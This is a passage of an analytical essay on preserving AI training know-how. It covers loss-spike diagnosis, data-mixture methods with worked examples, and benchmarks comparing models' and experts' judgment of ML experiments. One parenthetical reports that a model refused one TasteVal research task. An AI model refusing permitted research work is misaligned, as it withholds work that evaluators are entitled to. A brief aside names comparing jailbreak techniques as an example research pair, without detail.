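Chen and colleagues also found that weight decay delayed their failures and that smaller batches brought them on sooner. But precision was crucial in their models, and computing the final layer in a 32-bit format kept runs stable. The two teams probably had different problems with similar symptoms. In the chemistry team's model, a property of the feedforward layers (the parts between the attention layers) collapsed right after a spike, while the attention layers changed little. The fix for drifting logits might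 therefore not have helped that team.

Both papers report a diagnosis and the measurements that led to it, so engineers do sometimes publish more than fixes. An engineer with a new problem could copy their approach, but she would still have to decide which of a dozen possible measurements to make first while an expensive run was on hold.

Some spikes need no treatment. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a model trained on text and biological sequences, whose developers let every spike run its course, then compared checkpoints from before and after on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. Anyone could run this test, but only once the spike is over. During one wide spike in the largest K2 model, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still above normal 433 steps later, when the run went back to a checkpoint from about 2,100 steps before the spike began. Waiting for the spike to end so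 that checkpoints could be compared would have used even more computing on a damaged model.

Hardware and software faults further complicate the diagnosis. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that infrastructure problems are almost inevitable in large runs and often show up as spikes or divergence. It proposes averaging three checkpoints from before the collapse and resuming training from the result, which worked in a small model. This method is convenient because it doesn't require finding the cause, but it also doesn't reveal whether a chip is faulty.

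A fault may also leave the loss looking normal. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training a 3-billion-parameter model, describes one such case. About a trillion tokens into training, the team compared the model with its smaller predecessor and noticed that it was scoring worse than expected. The cause was a bug that gave several chips the same random seed for setting the model's initial parameters, and the team restarted training from the beginning. A team starting afresh after a pause could compare its model with an earlier one only if someone had kept the records.

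Public experiments can also show which parts of a recipe matter. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, removed the components of its recipe one at a time. Chen and colleagues report that removing the z-loss penalty made the results substantially worse. The early laser papers left out this kind of information.

Commercial laboratories differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. Microsoft AI gives the dimensions of the eight test models it used to check design decisions, explains how it compared them, and includes a section on training stability. It also reports that the best way to spread work evenly across the model's specialized parts can depend on how much work each part may accept, so a conclusion from one setting can easily mislead in another. Outsiders can't tell how many such findings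 the most secretive developers have, so there is much better reason to expect publication to catch up with practice at open developers than at secretive ones.

### Whether the remaining judgment is unwritten or doesn't exist

One reading of this history is that engineers are steadily writing down in open reports what was once left to judgment. In 2022 the public record consisted mostly of emergency measures. By 2026 it included derivations of mechanisms, formulas for remedies, tests of rival explanations and some failed attempts. A model trained on all of this would have more information about the causes of instability than the engineers who trained PaLM had at the time.

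The other reading is that the reports record fixes but not the skill of diagnosis. Most or all of this literature was available to the K2 Team, and its engineers still had to roll back the largest model 40 times. Judging by their restarts near step 200,520, they seem to have had no diagnosis to write down.

The K2 Team's data on all its runs suggests a third possibility, that nobody has the missing knowledge.

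| Pretraining run | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B (sparse) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had nearly five times as many spikes as the 32-billion-parameter one, although both trained on the same batches in the same order. Its learning rate was twice as high, but the 3.7-billion-parameter and 36-billion-parameter models had even higher learning rates and needed only six rollbacks between them. Neither size, data nor learning rate accounts for the pattern. *K2-Horizon* contains no evidence that an expert could have predicted that the 7-billion-parameter model would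 be the least stable of the smaller ones.

The team suspects that holding the learning rate at its peak causes a larger share of spikes to come later in training. In the earlier *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate was still fairly high. In the six newer runs that held the rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% came that early. The 0.9-billion-parameter run fits the hypothesis, since its learning rate fell and 91% of its spikes came early. Here an engineer's hunch has been written down, but the evidence so far is a comparison of a few runs that differed in other ways too.

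The distinction between unwritten and unknown matters for a pause. If engineers know how to diagnose spikes but haven't written it down, that knowledge is lost when they leave. If they are mostly guessing, successors with the same list of remedies and a similar budget can guess about as well. On the public evidence, guessing seems to be a large part of handling spikes at the largest scale, while the well-understood mechanisms are already well documented. Experience probably helps engineers decide more quickly what to measure and judge whether a published threshold applies to their model. Closed laboratories may know much more, but outsiders can't check.

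Researchers could learn more from the K2 Team's public logs of 58 training runs, which a pause would not stop them from reading. Repeating a spike is harder because the team usually kept only one checkpoint per 5,000 steps for the long term. To repeat a spike at step 199,555, for example, researchers would have to train from step 195,000. That would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring a run. Under such a treaty, researchers could study most causes of instability only in small models, where some of the mechanisms also appear.

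## Data mixtures: what is published and what is left to judgment

Engineers get slower and vaguer feedback on their choice of data than on training stability. A loss spike shows within minutes that something is wrong, while a poor data mixture may only produce a model that is somewhat worse than it could have been. Companies also tend to disclose less about data than about stability. If frontier teams have a lot of unwritten judgment, some of it is probably about data mixtures.

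### What the decision involves

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these choices in unusual detail for two models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Adding academic papers, code and other sources gave a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a training mixture of about 6 trillion.

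The team also had to decide how often to repeat each source. The pool held only 137 billion tokens of code, and the mixture used them about three times. Within each web topic, they repeated the best pages up to seven times and could drop the worst. Two shorter stages with their own mixtures followed pretraining. One was rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other was about one-third long documents.

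The resulting pretraining mixture was 76% web pages and 7% code. Microsoft AI trained its trillion-parameter model on 55% code and 15% web text. The categories don't match exactly, because Microsoft AI counts web pages about science and mathematics separately, but that can't explain a nearly eightfold difference in code. Both mixtures could be reasonable, since the two teams wanted different things from their models.

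### Why intuition is a poor guide to shares

The developers of GPT-3 trained on extra copies of Wikipedia because they considered it high-quality text. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later found that general web text had the strongest positive correlation with performance on a range of tests, ahead of Wikipedia. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reduced Wikipedia's share of the training data from 9.2% to 7.0%, and the model got better at trivia questions based on Wikipedia.

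Sources can substitute for each other or make each other more useful, so engineers can't value them one at a time. Microsoft AI found that adding PDFs or web pages about mathematics and science improved scores on a test of graduate-level physics, while adding code did not. Some effects are spurious. Microsoft AI also found that data meant to improve coding raised scores on a test of obscure general knowledge, because answers to the test had leaked into the training text.

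Engineers once dealt with all this by intuition or by trying many mixtures. Since 2023, researchers have published several ways to calculate the shares.

### Reweighting with a small model

DoReMi, the method in Xie and colleagues' paper, uses two small models to set the shares for a large one:

1. Train a reference model on some default shares.
2. Train a second model of the same size. At each step, calculate the excess loss for each source, which is how much worse the second model predicts that source than the reference model does (or zero if it does better). Multiply each source's share by e^(excess loss), then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
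3. Average the shares over the whole run and train the large model on the result.

If two sources have equal shares and their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, the new shares are 55% and 45%. A source gains share when the reference model has learned it but the second model hasn't yet. Random noise gains little, because neither model can predict it.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. This added 8% to the compute for the large run, and the large model reached the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps.

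DoReMi produced different mixtures with models of different sizes. With the 280-million-parameter models, one collection of web text rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, but with a billion-parameter model a different web collection gained most. *DoGE* (2023), which introduces a rival method, reports 15% for Wikipedia under its own method and 23% under DoReMi, using the same seven sources and models of equal size. The two methods agreed more closely on the combined share of the two web collections (48% and 50%).

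### Regression on many small runs

RegMix replaces this feedback between models with a regression. Liu and colleagues trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources, and fitted the regression to predict a model's loss from each source's share of the mixture. Predicting the loss for a million untried mixtures took less than ten seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predictions and trained a billion-parameter model on the result, which did best among 64 candidates of that size. Mixtures chosen this way also consistently beat ones that people had selected, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If people choose shares less well than a regression on tiny models does, losing their feel for it during a pause would do little harm.

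The RegMix paper describes its tiny models as having a million parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, found that models of that size were much worse at ranking mixtures than models with 15 million or more (a rank correlation of 0.73 with billion-parameter models, against at least 0.89). They then found from the RegMix code that its models were closer to 15 million. A footnote in the RegMix paper says that its counts leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which probably explains the difference. Although the method is well documented, a reader who took the number from the abstract could have built proxies that were too small, unless they had checked the public code.

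### A worked example with two sources

Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024 that loss falls exponentially as the share of a useful source rises. In the form given by *Aioli* (2024), the loss on a test is

loss = c + b × e^−(A₁p₁ + A₂p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the sources, each A measures how much a source helps with that test, and c is a floor that no mixture can get below. Across six collections of data, *Aioli* found that the formula accounted for 99.1% of the variation in loss on average.

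Suppose an engineer is mixing web text with code and has done three small runs:

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on prose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.40 |

Every extra 25 percentage points of code halves the gap between the loss on code and a floor of 1. It also doubles the gap between the loss on prose and a floor of 2. If x is the share of code, then

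loss on code = 1 + e^(−2.77x)

loss on prose = 2 + 0.1 × e^(2.77x)

If the engineer cares equally about both, the average loss is lowest when code makes up about 42% of the mixture. The formula predicts an average loss of 1.816 for that mixture, slightly better than the 1.825 of her best run. With the same runs and formula, the best share of code rises to 67% if code accounts for 80% of what she cares about, and falls to 17% if it accounts for 20%.

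She may also run out of code. If she will repeat a source at most k times, has N tokens of it and plans to train on R tokens, its share can't exceed kN/R. With 75 billion tokens of code, four repetitions and a run of a trillion tokens, the limit is 30%. She would then use 30% whether she wanted a balanced model or one that was mainly good at code, so collecting more code would help her more than a better formula.

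### Writing down the choices inside the method

Anyone using these methods still has to decide how many small runs to do, how large to make the models and which formula to fit. Chen and colleagues identified seven such choices and found that earlier papers often didn't justify theirs or contradicted one another. Each paper used its own kind of regression and reported a good fit. The number of runs partly explained this. With 25 runs, BiMix predicted best, but the exponential law did better with 75 or more, and RegMix's regression needed more than 118 to fit well.

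The published advice based on these results is to do at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, which means 75 runs for 24 topics, and to fit a separate formula for each test. It also recommends not fully trusting the best mixture the formulas predict, because the fit is imperfect. Chen and colleagues got better billion-parameter models by adding a penalty term for moving far from the sources' natural proportions, a correction an experienced engineer might have made by instinct.

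Their method can also reuse earlier work when sources change. Suppose a mixture contains three sources at 25%, 25% and 50%, and the engineer wants to add a fourth. The engineer treats the old mixture as a single source and calculates how to divide the total between it and the new one. If the old mixture gets 40% and the new source gets 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. In a sequence of five changes that ended with 64 sources, this took 216 small runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement. At the size they recommend, 216 runs take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 1% of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

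The formulas are still changing. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the law because the original can't be extended to larger models without further measurements. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its law chose better mixtures than the exponential law, RegMix and two others in all four experimental settings. Given what Chen and colleagues found about earlier comparisons, it would be sensible to wait for an independent replication. All the methods that rely on small runs also assume that the ranking of mixtures holds at larger scale, and the K2 Team and Microsoft AI have both seen that assumption fail.

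### What the Olmo 3 team chose by hand

The Olmo 3 developers used an early version of this method but still made many decisions themselves. When they optimized the shares of programming languages, they fixed the overall split at 75% web text and 25% code. They calculated the shares of web topics on an older dataset, because the new one wasn't ready, and expected the results to carry over. For the stage after pretraining, they tested the calculated web shares, saw no improvement over natural proportions, and dropped them.

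Ettinger and colleagues also had to find the sources. For mathematics, they considered 25 candidates in 80 short training runs and kept five. In a typical test, they trained one model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. One dataset did well but had restrictive licence terms, so the team made its own version using a different model.

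Some data sources exist only because someone thought to create them. To help their model handle a wider range of multiple-choice questions, the developers had a language model turn discussions from academic parts of Reddit into flashcards. In a short run, the flashcards raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about three points and slightly lowered mathematics scores. A mixing law could not have led them to the flashcards, because it only sets the proportions of sources already on the list.

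Finally, someone had to decide what to give up. The team trained two deliberately lopsided mixtures to see how the abilities trade off:

| Mixture for the second stage | Non-science multiple choice | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 78.1 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| No question-answering or instruction data | 69.6 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 77.4 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

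Ettinger and colleagues say that the final mixture "strikes a healthy balance". Most people would probably agree, since it comes close to the best score in the first two columns. But a company building a coding assistant might reasonably choose the mixture in the second row.

### Choosing the target

Microsoft AI made this kind of choice explicit. Its engineers looked for the mixture with the lowest value of

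0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

where each term is an average loss on private tests, measured relative to a reference model. Suppose a change lowers the coding term by 0.02 and raises the general-knowledge term by 0.05. The total falls by 0.005, so the engineers would accept the change. With equal weights, the total would rise by 0.006 and they would reject it.

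The report attributes the weights to the team's focus on code and reasoning. That focus reflects the team's priorities, and no experiment on mixtures could have shown that coding should get exactly half the weight.

A plain average involves a similar choice. Chen and colleagues averaged over 52 tests and counted different programming languages as separate tests, so an ability with many tests gets a lot of weight. The data needed to reproduce this target are public, but a newcomer might not notice that the target reflects a preference.

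### What developers disclose about data

Microsoft AI's 2026 report is fairly open for a commercial laboratory, which makes it a useful comparison with Olmo 3.

| | Olmo 3 | Microsoft AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | For every source at each stage | For seven broad families |
| Training text | Released, along with the larger pool | Not released |
| Names of sources | Given | Full list withheld |
| Target | Mostly public tests | Weights published, tests private |
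| Software for filtering and mixing | Released | Described in words |

Microsoft AI withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers, citing "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons." But the report includes some practical lessons. For example, training on Wikipedia's raw markup worked better than training on cleaned text, even though the markup is about three times as long.

Still, nobody could rebuild the mixture from the seven shares. More than half of the training text is code, but an outsider doesn't know which code, and Microsoft AI chose from hundreds of datasets. The shares also depend on how the engineers removed duplicates. When the same text appears in two datasets, they keep it only in the one that ranks higher in a fixed order, so a change to one dataset can alter the contents of another.

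Like the K2 Team, Ettinger and colleagues criticize developers who release model weights without the training data. They add that the leading open research on reinforcement learning builds on such models, so nobody can check whether the test questions were in the pretraining data.

### Who makes the final decision

Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 developers, has talked off the record with leaders at frontier laboratories about how they organize training. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, he writes that it is very easy to add people who acquire data or build tests, but that only a few people make the final decisions about architecture and data, and expanding that group "seems impossible". He also calls managing "yolo runs" a coveted skill. These runs go ahead with a technical decision that experiments don't yet support.

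This sounds like the kind of judgment that would disappear with a team, but the bottleneck could also have a more ordinary explanation. A company trains only a few large models a year, and each can have only one mixture, so a small group has to choose it even if the choice isn't very hard. The group's job is also partly political. Lambert warns against including someone's contribution to keep them happy, and a good decision-maker has to be able to refuse. He doesn't name his sources, so outsiders can't tell how much technical insight these people have.

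Microsoft AI describes a process with less room for instinct. The engineers grouped their datasets into about ten categories and alternated between adjusting the shares within one category and adjusting the balance among categories. They then trained a few promising mixtures with 2.8 times more compute and chose the best by measurement. People still set the target and capped repetition at eight. A published report is also likely to make a decision look tidier than it was.

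### What a model could have learned about data

A model trained on public text up to mid-2026 could have learned nearly everything needed to calculate the shares in a data mixture, including the formulas, how many runs to do and several ways the calculation can go wrong. It could also have learned from the Olmo 3 team's reports about sources that failed, such as four kinds of synthetic text that did worse than natural data. A capable model with a modest computing budget could probably replace a specialist on this part of the problem.

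A model might also have learned advice that no longer applies. If its training data described GPT-3's extra copies of Wikipedia, it might recommend the same today. Olmo 3's mixture is only 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, partly because those sources are small. Even seven copies of everything in the pool from both would make up less than half a percent of 6 trillion tokens. Advice about repetition is useful only alongside the amount of text available and the length of the training run.

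The model could not have learned what is in Microsoft AI's datasets, how it scores on tests outsiders have never seen, or the results of the several thousand small runs behind the published shares. Most of this is secret rather than hard to put into words. A company could hand the files to a successor, although the successor might have to renegotiate the data contracts.

Each source's share of the mixture would probably go out of date during a long pause. By 2040 the web would contain different text, presumably much more of it written by AI, and people might want other abilities from their models. The records of which sources failed, and on which tests, would probably stay useful longer than the final shares.

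The remaining skill is noticing a weakness and finding or inventing data to fix it. *Olmo 3* contains dozens of examples, so a model could have learned something about how people do this. But LM2LM used a fixed set of training data, so it didn't test whether a model could think of something like the Reddit flashcards.

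## Tests of whether models judge experiments as well as experts do

Researchers can test a model's judgment without knowing where it came from. They ask the model and an expert the same question, such as whether a change to a training recipe will help, and compare both answers with the result.

Some tests measure how well a model predicts the outcome of a given experiment. Others measure how well it decides what experiment to run, what to conclude from it and what to try next. A model could predict well and still choose badly. For example, it might correctly estimate the effect of every dataset on the Olmo 3 team's list but never propose turning Reddit threads into flashcards.

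### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two research ideas would do better. They took ideas and results from conference papers and compared only ideas tested in the same paper. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). For example, a pair might be two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, with their success rates on three benchmarks.

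The training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended in June 2024. They tested on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after that date, so that the answers would not be in the training data. Their system used a search tool to find and summarize related papers from before June 2024. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs then made the prediction.

| Pairs | Who or what predicted | Accuracy |
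|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | GPT-4.1 with the search tool, not fine-tuned | 51.9% |
| 1,585 published pairs | The full system | 77.0% |
| 45 pairs on language models | Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| 45 pairs on language models | Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| 45 pairs on language models | The full system | 64.4% |
| 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | The full system | 63.6% |

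Wen and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning did no better than guessing, but the scoring was strict. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so a score of 51.9% may reflect some knowledge if the model often contradicted itself. Models have improved since then. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 did well above chance at ranking changes to training recipes, even without any records.

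The fine-tuned model learned only from outcomes. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, using only reasoning that had led to correct answers, it scored 48%. They suspect the reasoning was poor because GPT-4.1 had been close to guessing when it wrote it. The contrast also fits the second view, since the model learned to pick winners from past results without anyone stating the rule. And because GPT-4.1 had probably read many of the older papers in pretraining, a stored model may hold some judgment that appears only after fine-tuning. This needs a fairly capable model, though, as the same training raised GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

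The comparison with experts is much smaller. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. Counting only the best expert on each topic, the experts got 27, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues identified the best experts using the same 45 pairs. Still, with so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%, so it may be no better than a good expert.

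An individual expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time. The experts therefore shared very little judgment on these pairs for a model to match. They were reading short descriptions of other people's ideas, and would presumably do better on their own projects, where they know the code and remember what has failed.

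Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas hardly affected it. They then had a language model suggest 289 other features that might influence it, such as more complicated mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature favored the winning idea and 68.5% when it favored the losing one. So the system relies somewhat on superficial features, but they don't explain most of its success.

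The unpublished ideas are the cleanest test, because no text about their results existed online. They came from a study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Each idea was paired with an existing method, and the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the existing method won, so always picking it might have scored well too.

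### Predicting the size of an effect

An engineer with limited computing power needs to know whether a change will help and by how much. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked models to estimate the effect of a change as a number. They used eight old contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, including ones on predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs and implemented them. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for plausible changes that would make the score worse, to get enough failures.

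Five models then predicted the new score after reading the old program, the proposed change and the code that implemented it. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 usable ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half of their variation with the real results. Under a simple statistical model, the idea a predictor ranks highest gives, on average,

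share of the best idea's gain = √R²

where both gains are measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 this is √0.49, or 70%. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, it is 36%.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of results in that contest), Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Scaling its predictions up would still be a mistake, because when it predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, an engineer should expect about 0.8. That figure is the slope from predicted to actual effects, calculated by dividing the R² of 0.49 by the slope from actual to predicted effects, 0.61. Large effects can be underestimated even when the predictions shouldn't be scaled up, because the largest real effects include surprises that a sensible forecaster would not have predicted.

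Models were less reliable about their own proposals. When Bansal and colleagues asked them for improvements, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's ideas helped, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. In the dog-breed contest, Astra suggested a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, though it expected this to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted that the score would worsen, by 1.29 standard deviations, but it improved by 1.00.

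Bansal and colleagues didn't test human experts, so their results don't show how 82% compares with expert performance. They also ran each idea only once, so some apparent prediction errors may be due to random variation in training.

*TasteVal* includes a similar test with an estimate of that variation. Its developers collected 1,173 experiments that models and people had proposed, and asked models to predict each one's score from the earlier experiments in its series. They divided each prediction's error by how much the score had typically changed from one experiment to the next. If scores had typically changed by 0.02 and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error was 0.5.

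Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. The developers reran 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds, and estimated that a perfect predictor would still have an average error of at least 0.211. The best models' average error was about halfway between these figures. The developers again did not compare the models with humans.

### Knowing when to run the experiment

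A prediction is more useful to an engineer if she knows whether to trust it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using 405 questions. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts about 20%. Both also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% right on questions they rated impossible to answer this way and about 80% on those they rated very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

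But the models did better on questions the experts had rated as feasible, so the experts knew better than the models which questions the models would get right. These models were from 2025 or earlier and the questions weren't about machine learning, so the weakness may not carry over to current models predicting training runs. If it does, an engineer could still use a model's predictions, but she would have to decide for herself when to pay for a real run.

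### How TasteVal measures choices

TasteVal tests whether models can choose experiments well. It gives each model a research problem and measures how quickly the model's experiments lead to a good solution. The developers keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train on them, but they published another task that they had decided not to use. In that task, the model being tested selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small model is then trained on the selection, and its average loss across the nine languages is the score.

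This is a small version of the data-mixture problem. The pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four to five times. Whoever makes the selection has to decide whether the repetition is worthwhile, which pages to throw out, and how many experiments to run to find out.

To separate judgment from programming skill, the developers divide the work between two roles. The Researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Coder may not suggest experiments or interpret results, and must send back any description that leaves out something important. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final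 score comes from a second, hidden set.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The developers paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Each model's average result over six runs per task was compared with that best human attempt.

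The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker run. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finished with after the full 40, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert instead passes the model's final 40-hour score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The developers combine the multipliers from different tasks with a geometric mean, so 8 on one task and 0.5 on another give an overall figure of 2.

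### What TasteVal found

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the best experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
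| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

In the last column, 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose multiplier is clearly above 1, and even its interval runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. Results differed enormously from task to task, and eight tasks are too few to average that out. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, so its figures rest on seven.)

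Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing, but its final scores were only 14% better, presumably because progress slows towards the end of a run and even a slightly better score can take many hours. Over time, models have become much faster at reaching expert-level results but haven't gone far beyond them. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

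Speed may matter most for a restart after a pause. A team trying to recover what engineers knew in 2035 would be aiming for a level people had already reached, so it would have less need for a model that could surpass them.

Some of what looks like taste also depends on how long a model thinks. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. The developers then tried a version that had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for the next result. Before a run, it often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions under which it would stop the run early. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the difference could be due to chance.

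Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as with the split. The human experts may have found the arrangement more awkward. The system sent back more than five of their experiment descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. But this used none of their chip time, and the system sent back fewer as they went on.

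### Noise, invention and hidden scores

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time. People were also quicker to abandon an idea that was going badly.

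Fable 5.1 did well anyway, so this carelessness can't have hurt its results much on these tasks, which the developers had designed to have low noise. It would do more harm if repeating a run took weeks. An engineer who mistook luck for progress in a series of small runs might then base the large run on that mistake.

The developers also checked whether the models had invented anything. They had another model compare 540 final solutions with the published literature and count a solution as invented only if some structural part of it had never appeared before. None qualified, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. Of those, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts, and 8% substantially changed one of the parts.

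TasteVal shows that the experts could get their results almost entirely from published parts. They added the ability to select and combine those parts for a new problem, and the best models now do this at least as efficiently as the experts. TasteVal can't show whether models are worse than experts at invention, because nobody invented anything.

In all these tasks the Researcher knew how the solution would be scored. To see how much this mattered, the developers hid the scoring rule on four tasks and removed the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version of the tasks, and it would surely have slowed them down too.

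Both models sensibly made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and searched for similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure is a large part of engineering judgment, as Microsoft AI's weights for coding and science showed, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, was noticeably better at it.

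### Research questions with no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave models research questions with no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches its training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips to write its own paper on each question. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the results.

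They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent in both cases was Claude Opus 4.8, which nearly matched the best experts in TasteVal, so the main difference must be in the task.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help, so programming wasn't the problem. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and the reviewers said these ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

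The trouble began when the agents tested those ideas. They tried each one on a small or artificial dataset, got a weak result and gave it up. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Another wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

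Each agent could also ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started over, although both had plenty of time left and had spent less than half of their budget for model use.

The K2 Team's engineers faced a similar choice after a loss spike and eventually rolled back much further. The agents made only the equivalent of short rollbacks and stopped with hours left.

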